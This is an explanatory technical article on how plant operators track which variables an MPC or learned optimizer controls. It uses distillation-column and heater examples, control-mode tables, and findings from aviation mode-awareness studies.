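# Operator mode awareness when an AI optimizer controls only some of a plant's variables

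## Operators, control loops and learned optimizers

A process plant, such as an oil refinery or a chemical works, runs day and night. Automatic controllers make most of the small adjustments, and operators in a control room supervise them. Since about 1980, many plants have added an optimizer above the ordinary controllers, which is a program that moves many valves and targets together, usually to make more product or use less energy. Some newer optimizers learn their behaviour from plant data or in simulation. An optimizer of either type often controls only part of the plant. Operators keep some adjustments for themselves, leave others to the ordinary controllers, and can take a variable from the optimizer or hand it back during a shift. Mode awareness here means knowing who or what currently controls each variable, and what the automation will therefore do.

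### A column and its control loops

A distillation column is a tall vessel that separates a liquid mixture by boiling point. A reboiler at the bottom heats the liquid with steam. The vapour grows richer in the lighter component as it rises, and a condenser at the top cools it back to liquid. Part of that liquid leaves as the top product, the distillate. The rest, the reflux, runs back down the column and washes heavier material out of the rising vapour. The heavier component leaves as the bottom product. More reflux makes the top product purer and more steam makes the bottom product purer, but each also upsets the other end of the column.

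In the loop that controls reflux flow, a sensor in the pipe measures the flow, a controller compares the measurement with a target value, the setpoint, and a valve opens or closes until the two agree. NIST, the US standards institute, describes control loops as the same repeating cycle of sensor, controller and actuator in its 2023 guide to the security of industrial systems. A loop adjusts one quantity, the manipulated variable (MV), to try to keep another, the controlled variable (CV), at the setpoint. Most such controllers use a PID (proportional, integral, derivative) formula, which responds to the size of the error, how long it has lasted and how fast it is changing.

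O'Reilly's *Description of Distillation Control* lists five controlled variables (CVs) on a typical column: the pressure, the liquid levels in the distillate receiver and the base, and the compositions of the two products. The five manipulated variables (MVs) are the condenser cooling, the reboiler heat, and the flows of reflux, distillate and bottom product. In a University at Buffalo lecture, the pressure loop adjusts the flow of cooling water. Vapour from the reboiler raises the pressure, and opening the water valve wider condenses more of that vapour. The composition loop works indirectly, through a temperature. Siemens' *Multivariable Model Predictive Control* (2009) explains, for its example column, that this is possible because temperature and concentration are related where vapour and liquid are in equilibrium.

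One control loop can set the target for another. For example, a top temperature controller may output the setpoint for the reflux flow controller, which moves the valve. The reflux flow is then a CV for the flow loop, while its setpoint is an MV for the temperature loop. Vendors also use "CV" differently. In Rockwell Automation's *Process Proportional + Integral + Derivative (PPID)*, it stands for the control variable, the controller's output, which is nearly the opposite of what an optimization engineer means by it.

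All these loops run on the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control computers, which also drive the operators' screens. In *Plant + Control System + Human*, Krebsbach and Musliner (2003) drew on visits to more than five refineries. They estimated that a single catalytic cracking unit, which breaks heavy oil into lighter products, has about a thousand readable points and a few hundred writable ones. Operators can't watch a thousand values, so the DCS raises alarms. Rosemount's *Foundation Fieldbus Blocks* (2000), a manual for instruments that run control loops, describes alarms for high, very high, low and very low values, and for a measurement that strays too far from its setpoint. Each alarm has a priority. Priority 1 conditions are not reported to the operator, and those from 8 to 15 are critical.

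In addition to the alarms, the plant has a separate safety system with its own sensors, logic and valves. It trips the plant, forcing it into a safe state, when a measurement passes a fixed threshold. On the column, it might cut off the steam at a set pressure. According to NIST, engineers often keep this system independent so that a failure in ordinary control does not disable it, although some newer designs let the two communicate. A trip protects people and equipment but interrupts production, and much of the operator's work is keeping the plant away from the conditions that cause one.

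### Who sets the valve

A control loop's mode determines who or what supplies its setpoint and output. The table applies the Rosemount manual's definitions to the reflux flow loop.

| Mode | Source of the setpoint | Source of the valve signal |
|---|---|---|
| Manual | None in use | The operator |
| Automatic | The operator | The flow controller |
| Cascade | Another control block, such as the top temperature controller | The flow controller |
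| Remote cascade | A program on a supervisory computer | The flow controller |
| Remote output | None in use | A program on a supervisory computer |

Remote cascade is the natural mode for an optimizer. According to Yokogawa's *YVP20S User Manual*, the mode is available only when a remote application is connected to the loop, and that application must write setpoints regularly. If it stops, the loop sheds, meaning it drops by itself to a simpler mode. On the Rosemount blocks, a loop in remote cascade falls back to automatic when no good value arrives within a preset time, and a loop in remote output falls back to manual. In the first case, the flow controller keeps running, but the operator is now responsible for the setpoint and may not have noticed the change.

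For this reason, the control system stores two modes for each loop. The target mode is the one someone requested, and the actual mode is the one running. When a flow sensor fails, the actual mode reverts to manual, but the target mode stays the same unless the plant's engineers have configured it to change too.

### Model predictive control

Adjusting one end of a column tends to upset the other, and single loops do not handle this well. Siemens simulated a column on which one PID controller held the top temperature by setting the reflux flow. When the top setpoint changed, the top temperature reached its new value without oscillating only because the engineers had tuned the controller to be slow, and the bottom temperature drifted. A sudden change in feed flow disturbed both ends, and the controller slowly restored only the top temperature.

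The engineers then put model predictive control (MPC) in its place. MPC uses an explicit model of how each MV affects each CV over time. To get the model, engineers step the MVs up and down and record what the process does. At every cycle the program predicts the CVs and looks for the moves that minimize a cost, which in the Siemens product is

$$J = (w-y)^T R\,(w-y) + \Delta u^T Q\,\Delta u$$

Here $w$ holds the setpoints, $y$ the predicted CVs and $\Delta u$ the planned changes in the MVs. A larger weight in $R$ makes the program keep that CV closer to its setpoint, and a larger weight in $Q$ makes it change that MV more gradually. On the simulated column, MPC read both temperatures and the feed flow and wrote two setpoints, one for reflux and one for steam. The top temperature now moved quickly to its new value while the bottom temperature held steady, and the feed disturbance had almost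 no effect. This is a vendor's demonstration, and the comparison favors MPC because the rival scheme had no controller on the bottom temperature. Still, the reason for the improvement is sound, because one program was adjusting both MVs with a model of how they interact.

*Model-Predictive Control Fundamentals* (Robinson and Cima, 2017) describes an industrial MPC as typically acting about once a minute and taking its inputs from the DCS. The MPC does not replace the basic loops. Siemens' *Configuration of the MPC10x10 for Tennessee Eastman Benchmark Process* (2014) shows why, using a simulated chemical plant whose reaction gives off heat and speeds up as it gets hotter. Without working basic loops, that plant is unstable, and its temperature and pressure can run away. The MPC writes six setpoints and leaves the other loops alone, so it controls only part of the plant even when everything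 is switched on.

The model in MPC is a grid, with MVs along one side, CVs along the other, and an entry wherever one affects the other. *Switching off*, an article by Boder, a consultant with 39 years in the industry, includes a small example. The grid matters a great deal to the person supervising MPC because they can use it to check, for instance, whether the optimizer might use reflux to correct the bottom temperature.

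### Learned optimizers

A learned optimizer also sits above the basic loops and does the same job, but its behaviour comes from training. The usual method is reinforcement learning, in which a program tries control moves, in simulation or on the process, and adjusts itself to increase the total reward that follows. Training produces a policy. *A Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (Bloor, del Rio Chanona and colleagues, 2025) writes this as $u_t \sim \pi_t(\cdot \mid x_t)$, meaning that given the state $x_t$ of the plant (temperatures, concentrations), the policy $\pi_t$ yields the control move $u_t$, or a probability for each possible move. MPC solves an optimization problem at every cycle, whereas a trained policy has done most of that work during training and goes more or less straight from measurements to moves. A learned controller has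 run a distillation column at an ENEOS Materials plant in Japan.

This recipe does not require a grid of MVs against CVs. If the policy is a neural network, what it has learned about reflux and bottom temperature is spread across its weights, the numbers that training adjusted. In *Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark*, Rosenthal (2026) makes this complaint about learned policies in general and thinks engineers can at best audit them after the fact. The complaint does not apply equally to every design. Some reinforcement learning methods learn a model of the process, and Bloor and colleagues describe a hybrid in which a learned agent sets the economic schedule while an MPC beneath it enforces the limits. They also point out that standard reinforcement learning does not by itself guarantee stability or that a CV will settle exactly on its setpoint. An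 operator who sees a small, lasting gap between a CV and its setpoint may therefore be seeing a fault or the policy's normal behaviour.

In Rosenthal's own design, simulated on a 40-stage column, a language model proposes new targets for the top and bottom compositions every five minutes. The basic control layer below it is unchanged. Each proposal comes with a written rationale, which is of some use but tells operators much less than a table of effects would. A separate check, with no learned part, simulates the next 30 minutes under the proposed targets. If any of nine limits would be broken, the check blocks the proposal and sends the last accepted targets instead, so the targets in force may be older than the model's latest proposal.

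Such a system's best results can be a poor guide to its performance on other tasks. In its strongest cases, which involved moving the column to new targets away from its usual operating point, the language model without the check accumulated at most slightly more than a third of the error of a well-tuned MPC. When it had to hold the column steady against disturbances, its error was about ten times as large as the MPC's.

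### The board operator

The board operator, named after the panel of instruments that the screens replaced, supervises all this. Colleagues in the field check equipment and turn valves by hand. From their refinery visits, Krebsbach and Musliner describe the operator's job as watching the state of the plant, adjusting control settings, carrying out planned work such as taking a compressor down for maintenance, and finding and correcting problems. Minor incidents often set off dozens of alarms and may need anything from one corrective action to hundreds over several hours. A major incident can trigger hundreds of alarms within seconds.

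Krebsbach and Musliner studied an incident in a catalytic cracker, where a temperature loop adds hot catalyst whenever the reaction cools. A blower failed, and half the combustion air was lost. The temperature fell for lack of oxygen, and the loop responded by adding catalyst, which would cool the reaction further. The official procedure called for operators to enter an absurdly low temperature setpoint so that the loop would stop adding catalyst. Krebsbach and Musliner conclude that the operator needs a mental model of the controller as well as of the plant, and the controller in this case was only a PID loop with one input and one output.

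In 2003 Krebsbach and Musliner described advanced control as something operators could only turn on or off. According to Boder, operators at most plants can also change the limits on MVs and CVs, and can drop the less critical variables from the optimizer and restore them later. A few sites restrict operators to an on/off switch and some essential limits.

Operators can also withhold a variable less visibly, by narrowing its limits. If an operator sets the upper and lower limits on steam flow almost equal, steam flow is still listed as one of the optimizer's variables, but the optimizer can hardly move it. Boder once troubleshot a large refinery scheme that operators had switched off and left off. Over time, they had set most of the upper and lower limits so close together that the optimizer could no longer optimize anything.

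Forbes, Patwardhan and colleagues warn in *Model Predictive Control in Industry* that when an MV or CV drops out, MPC calculates a new optimum with the remaining variables and may then move the remaining MVs in ways that nobody expected, though these moves may be right. They say operators who cannot make sense of an MPC's moves tend either to turn it off, perhaps for the rest of the shift, or to leave everything to it and blame it for every problem.

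The column shows how large the effect can be. Rosenthal gives its relative gain as about 36, which means that, once the column has settled, a small change in reflux shifts the top composition about 36 times as much when the steam is fixed as when a controller moves the steam to hold the bottom composition. When an operator takes the steam back and holds it constant, the optimizer is in effect controlling a different column. MPC at least recalculates with the steam marked as unavailable. Whether a trained policy adapts depends on whether its designers trained it for that case, and there may be no grid in which to look up the answer.

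Suppose the optimizer is writing the reflux setpoint, the operator has kept control of the steam, and the pressure loop is running automatically as usual when the top temperature begins to change. Hazard analysts who use STPA (System-Theoretic Process Analysis) would treat the operator as another controller and the optimizer as one of the things the operator controls. What must the operator know when the optimizer moves only some of the variables?

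## What "mode" means when each variable can be on or off

The operator must first know which mode the optimizer is in. A mode is a state of the automation that determines how it responds to a given input. The state includes the settings operators have entered, and the input is plant data such as temperatures and flows. Two states are different modes if the automation would make different moves in them for at least one input. Some learned controllers act partly at random, and their states are different modes if the same input leads to different probabilities of moves.

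This is close to common usage. Andre and Degani (1997), in *Do You Know What Mode You're In?*, describe modes as a system's different behaviours. Their first example is a universal remote control whose mute button silences the television in TV mode and does nothing in VCR mode. *Modes*, a set of DePaul University course notes on interface design, gives Saffer's shorter definition, "a fork in the rules", and a stricter one from Raskin, who calls an interface modal only if its current state is not at the centre of the user's attention. Raskin's condition would make the optimizer's mode depend on the operator's attention. In a control room it is more useful to treat the mode as a fact about the automation, which the operator can get right or wrong.

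### Counting the patterns

The engagement pattern is the list of MVs the optimizer may move at a given moment. Each pattern is a mode, because the same input can lead to different moves under different patterns. For example, two patterns might differ only in whether reflux is on or off. In some plant conditions, the optimizer would raise reflux when it is on but could not when it is off. The only exception is an MV that the optimizer would never move, and there would be no point in connecting one.

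If operators can switch eight MVs individually, there are $2^8 = 256$ patterns, including the one with everything off. Industrial optimizers are often larger. *Interactive Visualization for Diagnosis of Industrial Model Predictive Controllers with Steady-State Optimizers* (Elnawawi, Siang and colleagues) uses data from the catalytic cracker at the Burnaby refinery in British Columbia. The cracker's MPC has 64 CVs and 44 other variables. About 30 of the 44 are MVs, which the MPC moves, and it only reads the rest, as early warning of disturbances. Thirty MVs allow more than a billion on/off patterns.

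An MV can also be on but stuck at a limit. For example, the optimizer would raise the steam flow further, but the valve is fully open or the flow has reached the operator's upper limit. If each of eight MVs can be off, on and free, or on but stuck, there are $3^8 = 6{,}561$ combinations. Strictly speaking, an optimizer whose steam flow has drifted up to an unchanged limit is still in the same mode, because it is applying the same rules to a new input. But the operator still faces two cases, because steam responds to a disturbance below the limit and another variable has to respond once steam is at the limit. According to Elnawawi and colleagues, engineers in the industry sometimes call the set of free MVs and limited CVs the "state" of the controller.

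Degani once had a similar problem with a car's cruise control. In slow traffic on a rainy night, Degani set it to 40 miles per hour. When the traffic sped up, Degani pressed the accelerator and drove at 60 for about ten miles, with the cruise control still engaged but having no effect. By the exit ramp, Degani had forgotten about it. When the car slowed to just under 40, the cruise control took over again, and Degani lost control as the car sped into an empty intersection. The switches would have been in the same positions with no speed set, so checking them would not have revealed the mode. Similarly, an MV stuck at a limit is on but does nothing, and it may start to move again without anyone touching a switch.

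### Waste heat, steam and feed

An invented example, small enough to solve by hand, shows how much a single switch can change. A heater warms a plant's feed with waste heat from another unit and steam from a boiler. Let $A$, $B$ and $F$ be the changes in waste heat, steam and feed from their present values, in arbitrary units. Each unit of feed needs two units of heat, so the heat margin $A + B - 2F$ must not be negative. Waste heat and steam can each move by up to 5 in either direction, while the feed can fall by 5 but rise by only 2. A unit of feed earns 10, a unit of waste heat costs 1 and a unit of steam costs 3. The optimizer's problem is

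$$\text{maximize } 10F - A - 3B \quad \text{subject to} \quad A + B - 2F \ge 0$$

and the limits on each variable.

With all three variables on, raising the feed is profitable because each extra unit earns 10 and the heat it needs costs at most 6. The optimizer raises the feed by 2, which takes 4 more units of heat. Waste heat is cheaper than steam, so the optimizer adds all 5 available units of waste heat and cuts steam by 1.

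Suppose the operator switches waste heat off and holds it at 0. The extra feed is still profitable, but only steam can heat it, so the optimizer raises steam by 4. Steam now moves in the opposite direction, although the plant and the prices are the same. If the operator holds the feed instead, the plant needs no extra heat, and the optimizer replaces 5 units of steam with 5 of waste heat. If the operator holds both waste heat and feed, steam does not change.

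Each of these moves is correct, but an operator who had just watched steam fall by 1 could reasonably wonder why switching off a different variable made it rise by 5. Elnawawi and colleagues describe a similar case with two MVs, in which tightening the limits on one CV reverses the direction of an MV's best move. They add that the new move may be one nobody wants, such as a cut in feed or a rise in steam use.

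They also describe a real case from Burnaby. In the cracker, hot catalyst passes through a slide valve into the riser, the vessel where it meets the oil. The pressure drop across that valve has to stay above a safe minimum, or oil could flow backwards into the regenerator and cause an explosion. During an upset, the pressure drop fell to its minimum. One of the MVs that could raise it, the pressure difference between reactor and regenerator, was already at its limit, which had the same effect as if an operator had switched that MV off. That left the riser temperature and the feed rate. Engineers had assigned a cost to each, and because the riser temperature's was lower, the optimizer reduced the temperature several times over about 14 hours.

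Forbes and colleagues say that unexpected moves after a variable drops out are more likely in a large MPC, because it has many other MVs to rearrange. With several smaller controllers, operators can more easily anticipate the new optimum and have fewer MVs to watch, but one large MPC can optimize the whole process together. This is their judgement as experienced practitioners, and they give no figures for how often such surprises happen. The heat example supports their view, since even three variables can produce a reversal.

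### Why many patterns behave alike

Nobody could learn 6,561 separate behaviours. Fortunately, many of the combinations share one. For an optimizer that has settled, the response to a small disturbance depends on which MVs are free and which CVs are at their limits. Elnawawi and colleagues explain how engineers calculate it, by a method called partial pivoting. They start from the grid of gains, where each gain is the eventual change in one CV for a unit change in one MV. Let $K_{11}$ hold the gains of the free MVs on the CVs that are at their limits, and $K_{12}$ the gains of all the other MVs on the same CVs. To keep those CVs where they are, the free MVs must move by

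$$\Delta MV_{\text{free}} = -K_{11}^{-1} K_{12}\, \Delta MV_{\text{other}}$$

In the heat example with everything on, waste heat and feed have both reached their limits, so steam is the only free MV. The heat margin is the only CV, and it is at its limit of zero. Here $K_{11} = 1$ and $K_{12} = (1, -2)$, which gives $\Delta B = -\Delta A + 2\Delta F$. If waste heat falls by one unit, the optimizer raises steam by one unit. The plain grid has no entry linking waste heat to steam, because waste heat does not physically affect steam. The link exists only because the optimizer is holding the margin at zero. An operator therefore needs both the grid and the current limits to predict what the optimizer will do.

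With waste heat off, steam is again the free MV and the margin is again at its limit, so the same formula applies. In every pattern in the example where steam is on, removing one unit of heat from the plant after the optimizer has settled raises steam by one. The patterns differ in how the optimizer first moves steam (down 1, up 4, down 5 or no change). If larger plants are at all similar, the operator's expectations are most likely to be wrong just after someone turns a variable on or off.

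Two modes that behave identically do so only while conditions stay within some range. Suppose the operator switches the waste heat variable off after the optimizer has already raised it to 5. This has no immediate effect, because the optimizer could not have raised it further anyway. But if the operator later caps the feed at 1 below its original value, the optimizer would cut waste heat to 3 with the variable on, and can't with it off.

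On/off patterns also behave alike when no shared limit matters. If the plant had plenty of spare heat, the optimizer would minimize waste heat and steam and maximize feed, and switching any one of them off would not affect the others.

Most grids are also sparse. In a sample grid from Elnawawi and colleagues, with six MVs and eight CVs, 29 of the 48 entries are zero. If eight MVs fell into two groups of four with no CV in common, an operator could learn 16 patterns for each group, or 32 in all, instead of 256. Real plants seldom divide so cleanly. On another day at Burnaby, the optimizer raised the steam to a de-ethanizer, a column in the downstream part of the cracking unit, for several hours. The pressure drop across the column surged, and the optimizer cut the feed to the whole unit in response. An operator who treated the de-ethanizer as a separate group would not have looked there for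 the cause of the feed cut.

This may not fully carry over to a learned optimizer. When a zero in the grid separates two variables, the MPC calculation gives no reason to move one because of the other. In a neural network, every output can depend on every input. Training may weaken the irrelevant connections but isn't guaranteed to, so two patterns that are equivalent for MPC might not be equivalent for a learned policy.

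### Policies that do not re-solve

So far the optimizer has solved its problem again after every change of pattern. A learned policy could replace it, mapping measurements directly to moves. If the policy was trained with all three variables on and has no input showing which are on now, it will still output $A = 5$, $B = -1$, $F = 2$ in the same plant condition. If waste heat is off, $A$ has no effect but $B$ and $F$ do, so the heat margin is $0 - 1 - 4 = -5$.

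The table compares the two optimizers for several patterns, with each switched-off variable held at 0.

| Off | Moves after re-solving | Profit after re-solving | Heat margin, fixed policy | Profit, fixed policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A = 5, B = −1, F = 2 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Waste heat (A) | B = 4, F = 2 | 8 | −5 | 23 |
| Steam (B) | A = 4, F = 2 | 16 | 1 | 15 |
| Feed (F) | A = 5, B = −5 | 10 | 4 | −2 |
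| A and F | B = 0 | 0 | −1 | 3 |

The fixed policy is nearly as good as re-solving when steam is off, but wasteful when feed is off. When waste heat is off, the policy breaks the heat limit, and the calculated profit rises because the plant is not paying for heat it needs. An operator watching only the profit would think operation had improved.

The example is harsher than real life in that a real policy would measure the falling temperature and might correct it, depending on what it learned. If adding waste heat usually fixed low temperatures in training, the policy may keep requesting waste heat that isn't available.

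A learned policy sometimes copes better than MPC. *Quadrotor Morpho-Transition* (2025) simulated worn motors on a drone by weakening three thrusters by 10 to 20 percent and strengthening the fourth by 10 percent. Neither controller received any signal of the change, and the learned policy had never trained on it. The policy still recovered from considerable shoves, while the MPC failed almost every test. Weak thrusters are a milder problem than a missing one, but the result still shows that re-solving helps only if MPC has the right list of available variables. That list is easy to keep correct when an operator switches a variable on or off in the control room, because the control system records the change. A valve that sticks unnoticed is harder to handle, even for MPC.

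A learned optimizer that searches over combinations of actions can also re-solve when someone fixes one of those actions. *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Paduraru and colleagues, 2022) describes one that DeepMind and Google built for the cooling plants of a university and a commercial building. It had 12 actions, including temperature setpoints and the number of pumps to run. A learned model used 50 measurements and a proposed set of actions to predict the energy use and the quantities that had to stay within limits. Every five minutes, the program generated up to about 100,000 permitted combinations of actions, discarded those that the model predicted would break a limit, and usually took the best of the rest.

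The search depends on an accurate model. The older data came from the ordinary controller, which had kept many settings constant, and models trained on it often made predictions that did not depend on the actions at all. Even a thorough search with such a model could not show what a missing variable would do. After the engineers fixed this, the system saved about 9 percent of energy at one site and 13 percent at the other. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) treats the result as two live field experiments, not as evidence of a broad, lasting rollout.

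### Status inputs, masks and training

A policy that does not search needs another source of information about which outputs are unavailable, and the most direct is a status input. Marquis and Farhood (2026), in *Learning Families of Fixed-Wing Aircraft Control Policies with Hypernetwork-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies to fly a small simulated aircraft whose rudder or ailerons could jam. For each of three control surfaces, the policy received two numbers indicating whether the surface was stuck and where. Both would also matter in a plant. In the heat example, steam must rise by 4 units if waste heat is held at 0, but fall by 1 if it is held at 5.

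Marquis and Farhood considered training a separate policy for each failure and switching between them, but the number of modes grows too quickly. Instead, they trained single policies on many failures and compared two ways of supplying the status. One design added the six numbers to the other measurements. In the other, a second network used them to adjust the inner workings of the policy network. The second design did better on failures that changed during flight, which training had not included. This suggests that adding a status input may not be enough. Operators will eventually produce a pattern that training left out, and the way the policy uses the input affects how well it handles that pattern. Three jammed control surfaces on an aircraft are a much smaller problem than 30 switchable MVs.

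Without a status input, the policy has to infer from the results of its commands which variables are off. *CAPABLE* (2026) studies this problem for a robot arm with a faulty joint, and its tests include failures in joints that never failed during training. For ordinary switches, the plant can give the policy the on/off status directly.

Action masking works on a policy's outputs, removing unavailable moves before the policy chooses among them. *Integrating Human Knowledge Through Action Masking in Reinforcement Learning for Operations Research* (2025) describes a simple case in which the law limits how many times a program can use its "off" action. The mask permitted "off" only when forecast consumption was above a threshold. Without the mask, the program did not learn an effective policy. A yes-or-no mask does not suit setpoints well because they are continuous. *Excluding the Irrelevant*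 (2024) proposes masks that confine a policy to a permitted region, including regions where the allowed range of one action depends on another.

That last feature matters for a partly enabled optimizer. If the mask only fixes waste heat at 0, it doesn't restrict the other two outputs, and the heat margin still falls to −5. Adding the heat limit to the mask rules out cutting steam by 1 while raising feed by 2, so the policy has to choose a safe action, though perhaps not the most profitable one.

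The simplest approach is to ignore the optimizer's output for any variable that is unavailable. Luo and colleagues describe a cooling system that worked this way. The plant could cool water with its compressors or, in cold weather, without them, and each method used different actions. The optimizer always produced the full set of actions, and the plant disregarded those that did not apply. This can work when an ignored action doesn't affect the others, such as a setpoint for equipment that isn't running. Waste heat doesn't meet this condition, because the right amount of steam depends on it.

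The remaining option is to retrain. In *Closed-Loop CO2 Storage Control With History-Based Reinforcement Learning and Latent Model-Based Adaptation*, Fotias and Gaganis (2026) simulated an underground carbon dioxide store with 11 wells and a policy with one output for each. When one injection well failed, the policy still produced 11 numbers, and the software replaced the failed well's number with that well's minimum rate. Before the failure, good policies scored about 19.6. Retraining with the help of a learned model of the store brought the score to 17.7 in the best case. Direct retraining with the same amount of simulator time ended at 11.6, after scoring higher earlier in the run. The scores come from single runs, and some loss is probably unavoidable with a well missing, but the gap between the methods is large.

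That policy made one decision every two simulated years, which left plenty of time for retraining. But when an operator takes back the steam flow mid-shift, the optimizer has to behave sensibly within minutes, so its training has to cover the on/off patterns in advance. Designers could include all 256 patterns for eight MVs, each with a range of held values, but with 30 MVs they could only train on a sample and hope that the policy generalizes to the rest.

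### On, with no room to move

The refinery scheme that Boder troubleshot is a good test of the definition. It had separate controllers for a catalytic cracker's reactor, regenerator and several columns, all under one optimizer. Operators had narrowed, or clamped, most of the limits, including those on many of the CVs as well as the MVs. The CVs in such a scheme may include product analyses, temperatures and valve positions. Boder calls clamping the most common problem he has seen with multivariable controllers.

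The operators had switched this optimizer off, but with the limits clamped, switching it on again would have changed very little. By the definition, on and off had become almost the same mode. "On with normal limits" and "on with clamped limits" were different modes, because at the same temperatures and flows the optimizer would have made many moves in one and almost none in the other. Anyone judging the mode only by which variables were on would have got both comparisons wrong. Boder describes clamping as returning the plant to "a kind of 'setpoint control'", in which operators in effect choose the values themselves.

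The heat example behaves the same way. When all three variables are on but waste heat can move by only 0.1 in either direction, the optimizer raises steam by 3.9, almost the same increase as with waste heat off. When all three variables are limited to that range, the best possible profit drops from 18 to 0.6. If the plant then loses one unit of heat, the optimizer can make up only 0.4 of it.

Taken literally, the definition makes every new limit value a new mode, and nobody could keep track of that many. Counting each variable as off, free or stuck is a reasonable compromise because it preserves the difference that matters most to the operator, whether the optimizer can still use the variable. It requires deciding how narrow a range must be to count as stuck, and on Boder's unit the operators would have narrowed the ranges past that point one variable at a time.

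Elnawawi and colleagues note that people often tighten limits because of a faulty instrument or unusual local conditions, which can last for days or weeks, and then forget to restore them. Each forgotten limit can remove one of the optimizer's degrees of freedom, and the optimizer may then adjust a variable that operators would rather it left alone, such as the feed rate. A status display that shows only "on" and "off" will not show that a limit has been tightened.

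Too many limits also caused trouble for the learned cooling optimizer. Luo and colleagues had to give it 59 limits on its actions and 24 on the state of the plant, many of which the facility managers had never had to write down. Sometimes the limits conflicted and left no permitted combination. The optimizer then handed control back to the ordinary controller, so the problem was visible. In other cases the limits left some actions available but ruled out better ones. The engineers discovered this by comparing the optimizer's choices with those of the ordinary controller, which had several times taken an action that the optimizer would have chosen if the limits had allowed it.

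## What mode awareness is and how it is measured

An operator can know which variables the optimizer controls without knowing what it will do with them. Pilots have the same problem with autopilots, and the usual definitions of mode awareness come from aviation research. Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, define it as a supervisor's ability to track and anticipate what automated systems do. Andre and Degani define it as the operator's knowledge and understanding of a system's current and future status and behaviour, given its mode.

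Mode awareness has three parts: knowing which mode is active, understanding how that mode affects the system's behaviour, and anticipating the next mode change. According to Sarter and Woods, mode awareness with a simple device usually involves only the first. Pilots of automated aircraft need all three, and they must anticipate mode changes because the automation can make them without a command.

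Suppose the operator of the heater in the earlier example has switched waste heat off, which leaves the optimizer with steam and feed. Knowing the status means knowing that the optimizer has only these two variables and what their limits are. Knowing the behaviour means knowing that the optimizer will raise the feed by 2 units and the steam by 4 to heat it. The next change will come when steam reaches its upper limit of 5, which will happen if the plant loses one unit of heat. The optimizer will then have to cut the feed to cope with any further loss.

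Rosenkrans (2008), in *Autoflight Audit*, quotes a definition of mode confusion that covers only status and behaviour. A crew is confused if it is wrong about which mode the automation is in, or if it has a poor mental model of what the mode does. Andre and Degani pay more attention to prediction. They argue that to predict a machine's next behaviour, a person needs an accurate model of its states and transitions, information about the events that trigger those transitions, and a way to keep track of the current state. They want the display to keep track of the state so that people don't have to remember it. Degani's cruise control did not meet this requirement because its switches did not reveal its mode.

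### Two operators at the heater

An operator can read every status light correctly and still not know how the plant will behave. Suppose an operator knows that waste heat is off, that steam and feed are on, and what the limits are, but can't say whether steam will rise or fall. This operator can't recognize a fault, because a 5-unit fall in steam after the loss of waste heat would look as normal as a 4-unit rise. The operator also can't foresee that steam is heading for its limit.

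Suppose an operator believes that the optimizer uses extra steam to make up for any variable people take away from it. When a colleague switches waste heat off, the operator predicts that steam will rise, and is right by luck. The next day the colleague switches the feed off instead. The operator again predicts a rise, but waste heat replaces steam, which falls by 5 units.

Requiring the right reason in every case would be too strict, though. An operator might believe that the optimizer uses steam to keep the feed hot. This belief leaves out prices and limits, but with it the operator can correctly predict how steam responds to a small loss of heat once the heater has settled. A better test is how widely the operator's predictions hold, especially just after someone switches a variable. This test also suits a learned optimizer, since even its designers may not be able to explain a move.

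### Situation awareness, trust and vigilance

Situation awareness is broader than mode awareness. In the Boeing presentation *What's it doing now?*, Mumaw (2000) separates the pilot's understanding of the automation from the pilot's understanding of the airplane, which also draws on the weather, the terrain and the flight plan. In a plant, the equivalent of the airplane's state would be temperatures, flows and which equipment is down for maintenance.

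A person can know the state of the system they are operating without knowing which mode its automation is in. Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, describes an experiment by Diez and colleagues in which five pilots flew two simulated flights. The researchers interrupted them six times and asked them to recall as much as they could. The pilots remembered altitude, airspeed, engine power and position quite accurately but did much worse on the automation's modes. They could often report that some mode was engaged but not which one. The sample was small, but the comparison is between what the same pilots recalled at the same interruptions.

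Trust is a willingness to rely on the automation, and people can have too much or too little of it. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Paper mill operators, in contrast, rejected automatic controllers. An operator can trust an optimizer without noticing that it is off, or know what it is about to do and think it a bad idea. A trust questionnaire would therefore not show whether the operator knows what the optimizer is doing.

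Vigilance is the ability to keep paying attention. Mumaw and Billman, in *Limitations on the Use of Eye-Tracking Data to Understand Operator Awareness*, cite research showing that performance on a monitoring task can decline within 15 minutes. They add that pilots let their minds wander but can partly suppress this when they expect a short, important period. Knowing what comes next therefore reduces the need for vigilance. Similarly, Sarter and Woods say that pilots in cruising flight needn't watch the mode indications constantly if they can predict when a change is due and look then. An operator on a 12-hour shift has even more reason to time checks this way.

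### What pilots knew about the flight management system

Sarter and Woods tested pilots' knowledge of the flight management system, which can fly a programmed route from takeoff to landing. Fourteen of the 20 airline pilots had flown the Boeing 737-300 and averaged about 1,000 hours in highly automated cockpits. The other six were finishing their training for that aircraft. Each pilot flew a 60-minute simulated trip from Los Angeles to San Francisco. An instructor acted as both the second pilot and air traffic control, while an observer recorded what the pilot did and introduced failures. In quiet moments the pilots also answered questions about what the automation was doing, what it would do next, and how they would handle events there was no time to simulate.

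Fewer than six pilots had difficulty with routine tasks such as changing the route or building a holding pattern. The table shows how the pilots did on harder points.

| What the pilot had to know | Result among the 20 pilots |
|---|---|
| How to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 4 disconnected the autothrottle, 16 did not mention it |
| Which two main mode indications appear during the takeoff roll | 5 named both, 12 named one, 3 named neither |
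| When the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 knew the altitude, 8 knew only that it depended on altitude, 7 did not know or were wrong |
| How to leave approach mode once the aircraft is following the landing beams | 3 knew all three methods, 3 knew two, 7 mixed methods that work with ones that don't, 7 knew none |
| How the system holds its speed in two kinds of programmed descent | 9 knew for one kind, 8 for the other |
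| Where each kind of descent ends | 12 knew for one kind, 9 for the other |

In an aborted takeoff below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles towards takeoff power, so they move forward again if the pilot pulls them back without disconnecting it. Of the 16 pilots who did not disconnect it, 13 did not understand how the autothrottle worked during takeoff. The other three could describe it afterwards but had not used what they knew, a problem that Sarter and Woods call inert knowledge. One of the four pilots who did disconnect it did so only because it seemed to be standard procedure, and did not know what would have happened otherwise. A test of actions alone would not have distinguished this pilot from the other three who acted correctly.

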